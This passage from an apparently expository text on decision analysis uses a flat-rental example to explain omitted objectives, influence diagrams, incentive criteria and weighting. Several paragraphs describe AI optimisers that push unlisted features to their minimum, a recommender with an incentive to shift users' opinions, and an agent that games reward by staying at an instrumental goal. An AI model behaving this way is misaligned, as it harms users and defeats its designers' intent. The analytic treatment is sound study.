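In simulations by Butler, Dyer and Jia, the two-step method produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when the decision had only a few attributes and objectives. One likely reason for the exception is that the two-step method requires more judgements, each of which can be wrong. For the flats, direct weighting requires four numbers, one for each feature, while the two-step method requires four predictions, one for each arrow from a feature to a value, and then three weights for the values. The simulations also relied on assumptions about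 how large people's errors are, so they can't establish that real tenants predict their own sleep well. Still, the method separates two judgements that participants in the pollution experiment seem to have treated as one.

### Values missing from the list

A tenant who forgets to list sleep as an objective won't benefit from better predictions of it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how many of their own objectives people leave out. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing either an MBA programme or a summer internship. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about thirty, and marked which of those matched something they had already written.

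The three studies had 62, 70 and 28 usable participants. On average, they had written down 6.0, 6.6 and 6.8 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6, 7.7 and 7.9. Many of the missed objectives were important. Participants in the second study ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first. The internship students were still making their decision, and had a week to think about it and a reminder partway through. They still rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

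Executives also left out many objectives when asked to name them. Seagate, a maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company. Keeney talked to 12 of its leaders for about an hour each, asking what they wanted the company to achieve, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average leader named only 14. When they saw the combined list, they agreed it represented what the company wanted.

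People given a long master list may tick items that don't matter to them. Bond and colleagues reply that the students answered anonymously and were unlikely to rate such items as important. The internship students also rated a decoy that none of them had suggested, mentoring other employees, at only 2.9 out of 9.

The studies also count means and ends together, which makes their results harder to apply to a value graph. A student who lists "could lead to a full-time offer" but forgets "helps me make good networking contacts" may have left out only a means to the offer. If so, she can compare internships just as well without it, although she may overlook a way to improve one. The studies therefore don't show that people forget half of their fundamental values, and they didn't test whether incomplete lists led to worse choices.

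In a 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues studied why people forget objectives and what helps them remember. They first asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them which ones they had missed, and asked them why. In about 49% of the 78 usable answers, students said they had focused too narrowly, and in 36% they said they had thought too little.

In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8 objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for those who had no help. The examples may have focused their attention on similar objectives. Challenging people to extend a list they had already made worked better. In another experiment, 295 students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average, and then received one of six requests to add more. All the requests except a plain one to review the list included a warning that people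 typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

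The warning made the largest difference. Without it, four students in five added nothing. Students with a higher target also listed more objectives, although those who had to find nine found about five on average. The students rated their additions about as important as their original objectives, with averages of 7.2 and 7.3.

### What an omission costs

The harm from forgetting a value depends on how freely the options can be changed at its expense. Suppose each flat's four scores count equally, giving totals of 2.5 for flat A, 1.5 for flat B and 2 for flat C. A tenant who forgets about noise sees all three tied at 1.5 and may choose flat B, which is one point worse than A. She can't lose more than that, because she is choosing among three existing flats.

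A developer who builds flats to her specification has more freedom. If she mentions rent, size and location but not noise, he can save money on sound insulation and spend it on floor area, and he has a reason to keep doing so until the walls can't get any thinner. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. It describes an AI system whose designers have written down only part of what they want, but the proof applies to any sufficiently powerful optimiser with an incomplete list.

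In their model, a state of the world consists of several features, each with a minimum level. The person's true utility rises with every feature, and so does a cost function. A state is feasible only if its cost stays within a limit. The optimiser gets a proxy utility that depends on some of the features and rises with each of those. All three functions are continuous. The optimiser then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy utility is as high as possible.

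Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest level. To see why, suppose an omitted feature were still above that level. Lowering it a little would free resources that the optimiser could use to increase a listed feature. Proxy utility would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7 (these figures are invented), and no feature can fall below 0. True utility is then 16. An optimiser that pursues only revenue and quality, and shifts resources evenly, first raises true utility to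 20, when all four features are at 5. It then continues until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 and the other two reach 0, which lowers true utility to about 14.1.

Reducing an omitted feature to its lowest level may do little harm, so the second theorem adds a condition called *compactness*. For any level of true utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. If compactness holds and some omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough for compactness. Returns diminish in this sense when the value of a further gain in a feature, relative to the resources it requires, falls towards zero as the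 feature increases.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds compactness too weak in one respect and too strong in another. He imagines a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), in which true utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. An optimiser that pursues only happiness reaches about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If both features started at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second the lower limit on beauty keeps true utility from falling.

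The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, even though a proxy can do damage under such a function. If the threshold for a good enough state is set at that bound, every feasible state meets it. The set of feasible states is unbounded when one ignores the features' minimum values, as the condition does, so the set is not compact.

Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its lowest level and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than she was at the start. In the example, the start at 3 and 3 meets the condition, but the start at 2 and 2 doesn't. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, not utilities on an interval scale.

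Even under this condition, the result concerns where the process ends, not how fast it gets there. It also depends on each feature using up resources of its own. If any increase in floor area also made a flat quieter at no extra cost, the developer would have no reason to build thin walls, and the tenant could forget about noise without suffering for it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the harm. The optimiser can hold the omitted features constant, or the person can keep revising the proxy to cover the features that matter most at the time, while the optimiser works slowly and wastes nothing. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, and both remedies seem to need the missing measurements. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse overall. This is easier for a tenant with a one-year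 lease than for someone who has bought a flat, because the tenant can leave sooner.

Adding the wrong item to the list can also lead to bad choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, useful only for reaching the final goal, and mistakenly receive a small reward of M/20 at every step. Reaching the final goal gives a reward of M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If that takes a hundred steps, the final goal yields only about M/100 per step, so an agent that maximises its average reward will never leave the instrumental goal. Keeney's advice to compare options only on fundamental objectives guards against both this error and double counting.

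### Values about things nobody observes

Some values concern things that the agent will never observe. The tenant may want her friends to enjoy her company, not just act as if they do, and she may want the people who built her flat to have had decent working conditions. She could care about both even if neither affected anything she ever saw. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that human values in general are about the inferred things in people's picture of the world, rather than the observations from which people infer them.

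If he is right, a feature is only evidence about a value, and the feature can improve when nothing else does. For example, a tenant who judges her sleep by a tracking app's score could raise that score by switching to an app that gives higher scores for the same sleep.

The method of Butler, Dyer and Jia suits this argument because it attaches the preference to good nights and uses decibels only to predict them. A constructed scale also helps, since it can describe what the tenant wants rather than something that is merely easy to measure. But she still has to make the prediction, or place each flat on the scale, using what she can observe. She can correct a prediction about sleep by counting her good nights after she moves in. For the builders' working conditions, however, she may have only a certificate on the developer's website, and she may never find out if it is worthless. Adding more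 proxies won't necessarily help because, as Neth points out, a set of them can still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

She may also care about things that don't exist. Suppose she wants a flat without "earth rays", which she believes disturb people's sleep. She cares about the rays only because of her sleep, so sleep quality can replace them in the graph. But if she wants the ghosts of former occupants to be at peace for their own sake, there is no further goal that could replace this one. She can't use a constructed scale or a prediction model to find out which flat would satisfy that wish.

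## From options to features, with and without uncertainty

Once the tenant has chosen features she can observe, she has to find out what state each feature would have in each flat. The outcome function records these states. In its simplest form, it gives each feature of each flat a single state, with no uncertainty.

### One state for each feature

Three flats and four features make twelve entries. McKinlay and colleagues require each entry to be a state that the feature can have, so the entry for night noise can't be "€900", and each option must have exactly one state for each feature.

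Their own example contains an error that a program checking both requirements would catch. An automatic sprinkler can switch on or stay off, and the features are whether the garden gets watered and whether the sprinkler uses water. One of the four printed entries is mislabeled. It gives "not watered" as the state of water use with the sprinkler on, when it should give the state of the garden with the sprinkler off. As a result, water use has two states when the sprinkler is on, one of them impossible, and the garden has no state when the sprinkler is off.

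If one state seems too few for a feature, McKinlay and colleagues advise splitting it. For example, if the street outside a flat is quiet during the week and loud at weekends, night noise becomes two features, weekday noise and weekend noise, with one state each.

### Lancaster's characteristics

Economists have a similar device. Kelvin Lancaster argued in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) that people want goods for their characteristics, such as the nutrients and flavour of a meal, and not for the goods themselves. Most goods have several characteristics and share some of them with other goods. In the simplest version of his model,

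z = Bx

where x lists the amount of each good, z lists the total of each characteristic, and the matrix B shows how much of each characteristic one unit of each good provides. With invented figures for two foods, B might be:

| | One portion of beans | One portion of rice |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8 g | 4 g |
| Fibre | 6 g | 1 g |

Two portions of beans and one of rice provide (2 × 8) + (1 × 4) = 20 g of protein and (2 × 6) + (1 × 1) = 13 g of fibre.

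Lancaster's matrix, like the outcome function, separates facts from tastes. Two shoppers face the same matrix and differ only in how much they want of each characteristic. Adding a new product therefore only requires adding a column. If a fourth flat comes on the market, the tenant can look up its rent, size, noise and travel time and compare it with the others without developing a separate taste for it.

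Adding amounts makes sense for protein, but not for everything a tenant cares about. If the table of flats were treated as a matrix, choosing B would be x = (0, 1, 0) and renting both B and C would be x = (0, 1, 1). The totals for rent (€2,700) and floor area (140 m²) would be correct, but those for journey time (35 minutes) and night noise (110 dB) would be meaningless. Lancaster knew that goods can have different characteristics together than apart, as when a meal and company make a dinner party, and he allowed for this by including activities that use several goods at once. The outcome function avoids the problem by treating each option as a whole, so renting both flats, if seriously considered, would be a fourth option with its own entries.

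Lancaster also kept prices out of the matrix, because in his model they only limit what the shopper can buy. The tenant lists rent as a feature because she would rather pay less even when she can afford more.

### When the tram may close

Flat B is ten minutes from the centre by tram. Suppose the city is considering closing the line, which would make the journey 40 minutes, and the tenant thinks closure is as likely as not. From flat C she would cycle, which takes 25 minutes whatever happens to the tram.

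She could split travel time into "travel time if the tram runs" and "travel time if it closes". Flat B's states would be 10 and 40 minutes, and flat C's would be 25 and 25. Each entry would have one state again, but the table wouldn't show how likely closure is. She could express that likelihood only by giving one feature priority over the other. A closure she considers unlikely would then look the same as one she wouldn't mind.

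Or she could use the average travel time, which for flat B is (10 + 40)/2 = 25 minutes, the same as for flat C. Whether the average is good enough depends on how her fun changes with travel time. To find out, she scores each possible journey, multiplies each score by its probability, and adds the results. If a ten-minute journey scores 1 and a 40-minute journey scores 0, flat B's expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

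| How fun depends on travel time | B, tram runs | B, tram closes | B, expected | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly as the journey gets shorter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Requires 20 minutes or less | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Requires 30 minutes or less | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the same average of 25 minutes, flats B and C can tie, or either can be better. Averaging the minutes before scoring gives the right answer in the first row because the score there follows a straight line. In the other rows, it would give flat B the score of a 25-minute journey, which she would never make from there.

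The general rule is:

expected utility of an option = sum over all possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that option) × (utility of the outcome)

The utilities must be on an interval scale because the calculation uses the distances between them. An outcome here is a combination of states, one for each feature. Listing the probabilities for each feature separately can lose information, as a further detail about the tram shows.

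Suppose the tram runs past flat B's bedroom window, and night noise would fall from 60 dB to 40 dB without it. If the tram runs, the journey is short, so fun scores 1 and quiet scores 0. If it closes, fun scores 0 and quiet scores 1. A tenant who adds the two scores gets 1 either way, while a tenant who needs both, and so multiplies them, gets 0. But if the second tenant gave each feature a probability of 0.5 and treated them as independent, she would calculate an expected score of 0.25, from a one-in-four chance of a short journey and a quiet night together, which can't occur. The same mistake wouldn't change the expected score of the tenant who adds, because 0.5 + 0.5 is still 1.

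### Influence diagrams

In an influence diagram, the tram would get its own node, with arrows to travel time and noise. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes the kinds of node and how an arrow's meaning depends on where it leads. He calls the last kind in the table a value node, and others call it a utility node. The term "payoff node" avoids confusion with values such as comfort.

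| Node | Example | Meaning of an arrow into it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which flat to rent | The tenant will know this before she chooses |
| Chance | Whether the tram closes | The probabilities may depend on this |
| Deterministic (a chance node with no doubt left) | Travel time | The state follows from this and the node's other inputs |
| Payoff | Fun | The payoff depends on this |

An arrow into the decision can change what the tenant should do. Without one, she must sign a lease before the city announces its plans. If fun rises evenly as travel time falls, flats B and C each give her an expected fun of 0.5. An arrow from the tram to the decision means that she can wait for the announcement. She then chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives a choice for each thing she might learn. Her best policy is to take B if the tram stays and C if it closes, which gives an expected fun of 0.5 × 1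 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The announcement is therefore worth 0.25 on the fun scale.

If fun requires 20 minutes or less, the announcement is worth nothing. Even if she hears that the tram will close, she has no better flat to choose, so her expected score stays at 0.5. As Shachter points out, free information can't make her worse off, because she can always choose as she would have without it.

Omitting an arrow between two uncertain quantities is a stronger assumption than drawing one. An arrow allows the probabilities of one quantity to depend on the other, while omitting it can rule out that dependence. Shachter's example is a 1956 model of contract bidding, which assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids give it no more information about what the contract is worth. This is wrong because winning an auction is evidence of having bid too much. Analysts noticed the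 error only after studying bids that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars for Gulf Coast leases. Shachter thinks a drawing would have exposed the assumption much earlier.

### From influence to relevance

Howard and Matheson chose the name "influence diagram", but Howard came to regret the word "influence". The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* explains that he prefers "relevance" because an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowing about one is relevant to knowing about the other, not that one causes the other. In his later terms, a diagram with only uncertainties is a "relevance diagram", and one that also has decisions and payoffs is a "decision diagram".

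Shachter illustrates the difference with a vehicle that needs a full tank to complete a mission. One diagram has arrows from the tank to the gauge and from the tank to the mission. Another has an arrow from the gauge to the tank and one from the tank to the mission. Both allow the same probabilities, so either works for predicting the mission's success from the gauge. But if the driver can move the needle by hand, reading the second diagram's arrows as causes would imply that moving the needle fills the tank. When a diagram is used to choose an action, the arrows leading from the decision must therefore show what the action causes.

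Flat B's travel time depends partly on the tenant's choice and partly on the city's. Shachter describes a *canonical form* that separates such mixtures. The uncertainty goes into a node that the decision doesn't affect, and whatever the decision does affect becomes a deterministic node. In his example of an oil company, the amount it spends on drilling depends on whether it drills and on what drilling would cost. In the tenant's case, travel time depends on the flat and on the tram:

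| | Tram runs | Tram closes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 40 min | 40 min |
| Flat B | 10 min | 40 min |
| Flat C | 25 min | 25 min |

This is an outcome function with one more input, the state of the tram. Each flat has exactly one travel time in each state, so McKinlay and colleagues' requirement holds within each column. Their model does not include the probabilities of the columns, so the tenant would have to add them.

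### Payoffs with a structure of their own

The first influence diagrams had exactly one payoff node, according to *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super value nodes* (Luque and Díez, 2010). Such a diagram would have put all the tenant's concerns into a single table and couldn't have shown that travel time affects fun while floor area affects comfort. Tatman and Shachter's *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (1990) introduced the *super-value node*, which combines the payoffs of the nodes that point to it, for example by adding or multiplying them.

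In the flats example, the values thrift, fun and comfort become payoff nodes, and the root becomes a super-value node above them. The value graph then sits on top of an influence diagram. Shachter draws Keeney's objectives hierarchy for car safety in the same notation.

The separation also saves work. If each of the four features had ten possible states, a single payoff table would need 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 entries. Separate tables need only 120 entries (10 for thrift, 10 for fun and 10 × 10 = 100 for comfort), plus a rule for combining the three results. Tatman and Shachter wanted to bring dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving a series of smaller ones, into influence diagrams. When the root is a sum, the tenant can work out expected fun from travel time alone and add it to the rest. She couldn't do this if she needed fun and comfort together.

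Splitting the payoff this way requires a judgement about which concerns are separate. The usual view in decision theory leaves that judgement to taste. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that knowledge of causes should constrain it. He begins by defining the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already there:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The values of two things can be added when u(x | y) = u(x), meaning that x adds the same amount with or without y. A headache pill doesn't meet this condition, because it is worth more to someone with a headache. But someone who learns that the pill does nothing should no longer value it more when they have a headache.

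Vassend's condition generalises this. Once a variable's direct effects are given, the value that the variable adds must not depend on anything else, except things that helped to cause it. In his medical example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also trigger an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. The risk factor matters to a doctor who doesn't yet know how the patient will react. Once she takes as given whether the symptoms are relieved and whether the reaction occurs, the risk factor no longer affects the value of giving the drug.

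The exception for causes matters for the tenant who wants the people who built her flat to have had decent working conditions. Those conditions came before the flat, so she can still care about them even when she knows everything about the finished rooms. A strict consequentialist might object, but Vassend's condition allows it.

The condition applies only if the graph includes every effect that two of its variables share. Someone might value orange juice and a medicine separately until she learns that they cause a nasty side effect together. This makes the condition hard to refute, because any apparent violation in a tenant's preferences could be due to a shared effect missing from the graph. The condition is probably more useful as a prompt to look for missing arrows than as a test of whether the tenant's preferences are rational.

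### What the arrows reveal before any numbers

A *causal influence diagram* is an influence diagram in which every arrow stands for a causal relation, and arrows into decisions also show what the agent knows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the diagram alone to study what an agent might want to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then gives an exact criterion for identifying the features that an agent may have reason to control through its decision.

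They call such a reason an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one on a feature X, take an optimal policy and replace the state of X with the state it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's other effects stay as they were. Write U for the total payoff, and U with the subscript X_d for the payoff after this replacement. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

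E[U_(X_d) | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

where E stands for the expected value. Without the tram problem, and with all four scores counting equally, flat A is the best choice with a total of 2.5. Now give flat A the ten-minute journey that the tenant would have had from flat B, but keep A's rent, size and noise. The total rises from 2.5 to 3.5, so there is an incentive on travel time. No landlord offers this combination. The definition uses it to isolate the part of her choice's effect that runs through travel time.

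The criterion needs no scores. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → payoff

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of its functions and probabilities produces that incentive. To prove the first half of the result, note that if no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to a payoff, changing X doesn't change the payoff. In both cases the two expected values are equal. For the other half, Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a path runs from the decision through X to a payoff, one can choose functions for the nodes along it that produce the incentive.

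A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. If all three flats were equally loud, the path from the choice of flat through noise to the payoff would still exist, but noise would give the tenant no reason to choose one flat over another.

The absence of a path is more informative, because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. Her choice of flat determines her postcode, but if no arrow leads from the postcode to anything she cares about, the change of postcode is a side effect and not a reason for her choice. Whether the tram line closes affects her payoff, but her choice of flat doesn't affect whether it closes. She would gain from being able to keep the line open, so it has what decision analysts call *value of control*, but she has no instrumental control incentive on it.

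The criterion for value of control is a directed path from X to a payoff that remains after removing the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help the agent choose. The path may run through the decision. In a 2019 example by Everitt and colleagues, a system uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how much a person should eat. Better tracker software wouldn't directly make anyone fitter, but it would improve the recommendation. Similarly, a more accurate noise meter could help the tenant choose without making any flat quieter.

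The 2021 paper applies the control criterion to software that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect her clicks, so there is a path from posts to clicks through opinions. The software may do better by shifting her opinions until her clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Her opinions then have no path to the reward. This works only if the separate model correctly predicts what she would have clicked before the posts changed her mind.

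Later work has applied the criterion more than it has changed it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive from an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, but finds that both have the same graphical criteria. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion unchanged to compare two ways of training AI agents. An agent that optimises only its current step, with an overseer's approval as part of the reward, has a control incentive on the current state and its rewards but not on later ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise reward over many steps, has a control incentive on all of them. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) covers diagrams with several decisions, but it addresses which observations are useful rather than control.

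Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. In a CAVA model, their criterion also can't exclude any feature if we draw the choice of flat as a decision with an arrow to each feature and treat the root as the only payoff. McKinlay and colleagues' conditions require every feature to influence a value and every value to lead to the root, so every feature lies on a path from the decision to the payoff. (The arrow from quiet to comfort may mean "is part of" rather than "causes", in which case it belongs to the calculation of the payoff.) The tenants who put thrift, fun or comfort first share one graph, and the criterion allows each of them a reason to control cost, travel time, floor area and noise.

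## Weighing values with numbers

The three tenants who put thrift, fun or comfort first differ in how much each feature counts for them. A model can express this by giving every feature a *weight*, multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results.

### The additive model

Decision analysts call this rule the additive model:

total for an option = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × the option's score on it)

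The weights add up to 1, so an option that is best on everything gets a total of 1 and one that is worst on everything gets 0. Suppose the thrifty tenant gives thrift 0.4, fun 0.3 and comfort 0.3, and divides comfort evenly between floor area and quiet. Then:

- Flat A: (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.15 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 1) = 0.625
- Flat B: (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.5
- Flat C: (0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.5) = 0.375

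She should take flat A. With other weights, the same scores lead the other two tenants to flats B and C.

| Puts first | Cost | Travel time | Floor area | Quiet | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.625** | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Fun | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.350 | **0.700** | 0.450 |
| Comfort, with space before quiet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.300 | **0.625** |

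The last tenant gets flat C only because she cares more about space than about quiet. If she split the 0.6 for comfort evenly between the two, flat A would win by 0.65 to 0.55.

The weights also determine how flats A and C compare for comfort, which the graph left open. With an even division, both score 0.75, so they are now tied, a new judgement that the tenant may not have noticed making.

### When adding is allowed

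Adding up the contributions of features assumes that what one feature contributes doesn't depend on the others. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a condition that one can test by asking questions. Two features are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the agent ranks their combinations the same way whatever values the other features share across the options.

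For example, a tenant might prefer €900 rent and a 40-minute journey to €1,200 rent and a 10-minute journey when both flats are small and loud. If rent and travel time are preferentially independent of size and noise, she must have the same preference when both flats are large and quiet. When every group of features passes this test, the features are *mutually preferentially independent*. In that case, if at least three features matter to her and some technical assumptions such as continuity hold, an additive function represents her preferences among options whose outcomes are certain.

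With only two features, no third feature can change the trade-off between them, so the test is too weak and analysts need a further condition. With three or more, passing the test shows that some set of scores and weights will work, but those scores may not be straight-line.

While working with Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies, Keeney found that the trade-off between retained earnings and one group's pay depended on other groups' pay. The planners had considered splitting pay rises into three features: one for senior principals, one for junior principals and associates, and one for candidates to become associates. They would have given up more retained earnings to raise the candidates' pay if the other two groups were getting large rises, because leaving the candidates behind would then have been unfair. The planners went back to a single feature for pay and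 considered fairness when they judged it.

This is enough if the additive total only has to rank the options. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) add *difference independence* in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* for cases where differences between totals must also show how much better one option is than another. In the tenant's case, this means that going from 60 dB to 40 dB must be as large an improvement in a small flat as in a large one.

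Gambles need a stronger condition still. Suppose a coin toss decides the tenant's rent and journey, with size and noise fixed:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €900 and 10 min | €1,500 and 40 min |
| Gamble 2 | €900 and 40 min | €1,500 and 10 min |

Each gamble gives her an even chance of either rent and an even chance of either journey. With the thrifty tenant's weights, rent and travel time contribute 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35 to the expected total in both. But a tenant who dreads paying the most for the worst journey would choose the second gamble, where that can't happen. Her preferences may still be additive among flats whose rent and travel time are certain. An additive utility for gambles requires *additive independence*, which means she cares only about the chances for each feature separately, not how their states combine.

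Keeney's paper gives a theorem for agents who may not meet this requirement. Take three or more features, and suppose that one of them, paired with any other, is preferentially independent of the rest. Suppose also that the agent's ranking of gambles on that one feature doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Her utility u is then either additive or has the multiplicative form

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁·u₁) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂) × … × (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ)

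where uᵢ is the utility of feature i from 0 to 1, kᵢ is the utility of having that feature at its best and everything else at its worst, and k is a constant. The additive form applies exactly when the kᵢ add up to 1.

At Woodward-Clyde, the kᵢ values for all ten features added up to 4.505, far above 1. Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, considered the best level of retained earnings, with everything else at its worst, as good as a 67% chance of having everything at its best and a 33% chance of having everything at its worst. That made kᵢ 0.67 for earnings. The planners thought that a firm with high earnings could use them to repair most of its other problems. This was truer over a short period. When Nair considered one year's results instead of three, his figure was 75%, since a firm can make up for one bad year in the next.

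### What a minute is worth

In an additive model, weights imply prices. The thrifty tenant's weight of 0.3 for travel time covers the 30 minutes between the longest journey and the shortest, and her 0.4 for cost covers the €600 between the highest rent and the lowest:

- one minute is worth 0.3/30 = 0.01
- one euro is worth 0.4/600 = 0.00067
- so one minute is worth 0.01/0.00067 = €15 a month

This is her *trade-off rate* between travel time and rent. By the same method, a square metre is worth about €5.63 a month to her and a decibel €11.25. The rates are constant because the scores follow straight lines. If the scores followed curves, the first minute saved could be worth more than the last.

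She can now compare flats A and B in euros. Flat B saves her 30 minutes, worth €450. But it costs €300 more, is 20 m² smaller (€112.50) and is 20 dB louder (€225), disadvantages that add up to €637.50. Flat A is therefore better by €187.50 a month, which is equivalent to the 0.125 difference between their totals.

Prices like these are easier to question than weights. Few people know if 0.15 is the right weight for quiet, but a tenant can ask herself whether she would pay €225 a month to get from 60 dB to 40 dB. The tenant who expected ten more good nights from that difference, worth €10 each to her, would pay only €100. If she keeps cost at 0.4, she should lower quiet to 0.4 × 100/600, or about 0.07, then rescale all the weights so they add up to 1 again.

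### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a fourth flat comes on the market. Flat D costs €2,700, is 25 minutes from the centre, and has 70 m² and a night noise level of 50 dB. It matches flat C on travel time and noise but is worse on rent and size, so nobody who prefers low rents and large flats would choose it over flat C. But adding it widens the gap between the lowest and highest rents from €600 to €1,800. On the new scale, flat A still scores 1 for cost, but flat B rises from 0.5 to 0.833 and flat C from 0 to 0.667.

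| Flat | Before flat D | With D, weights unchanged | With D, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.625** | 0.625 | **0.792** |
| B | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.722 |
| C | 0.375 | **0.642** | 0.653 |
| D | | 0.300 | 0.167 |

If the tenant keeps the same weights, the order of the first three flats reverses, and she ends up in flat C because of a flat she would never rent. Her weight of 0.4 now covers €1,800 instead of €600, so each euro counts a third as much and the price of a minute rises from €15 to €45. To keep it at €15, she has to triple the weight of thrift relative to the others, which gives 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing these by their sum of 1.8 gives 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. These weights restore the original order.

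*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* describes the same problem in environmental decisions, where the ranking can depend on the choice of scoring scales if the weights stay fixed. The tenant could also keep her old scale and give flat D a score outside its range. D would then score −2 for cost and −0.5 in total, and the other flats' totals would not change.

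The statement "thrift has a weight of 0.4" is meaningless without a range, such as "for a difference of €600". *Swing weighting* includes the range in the question. The tenant imagines a flat with the worst level of every feature on offer (€1,500, 40 minutes, 50 m² and 60 dB). She chooses the feature she would most like to move to its best level, such as the rent, and gives that swing 100 points. She then rates the other swings against it.

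| Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from €1,500 to €900 | 100 | 100/250 = 0.40 |
| Travel time from 40 to 10 min | 75 | 75/250 = 0.30 |
| Floor area from 50 to 90 m² | 37.5 | 37.5/250 = 0.15 |
| Noise from 60 to 40 dB | 37.5 | 37.5/250 = 0.15 |

With flat D on the list, rents would range from €900 to €2,700, a difference of €1,800. Thirty minutes of travel time at €15 per minute are worth €450, a quarter of that difference, so travel time should get 25 points instead of 75. Floor area and noise should get 12.5 each. Dividing the points by their new sum of 150 gives the rescaled weights without any separate correction.

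The *trade-off procedure* replaces the points with a choice between two imaginary flats. Both have the worst size and noise. One has the worst rent, €1,500, but the best journey, 10 minutes. The other has the worst journey, 40 minutes, and the tenant lowers its rent until she likes both flats equally. If she stops at €1,050, a saving of €450 is worth as much to her as cutting the journey from 40 minutes to 10. A rent of €1,050 scores 0.75, so travel time gets 0.75 times the weight of cost.

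Nair answered questions of this kind for Woodward-Clyde. He judged that raising retained earnings from zero to 3% of fees was worth as much as raising annual growth in the retirement plan from zero to 30%. Retained earnings of 3% had a utility of 0.66, so the retirement plan got 0.66 times the weight of retained earnings. Two years earlier, a planning committee had assigned weights to the firm's objectives without explicitly considering the ranges, and Keeney lists this first among the shortcomings of the committee's work.

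### Do people adjust their weights?

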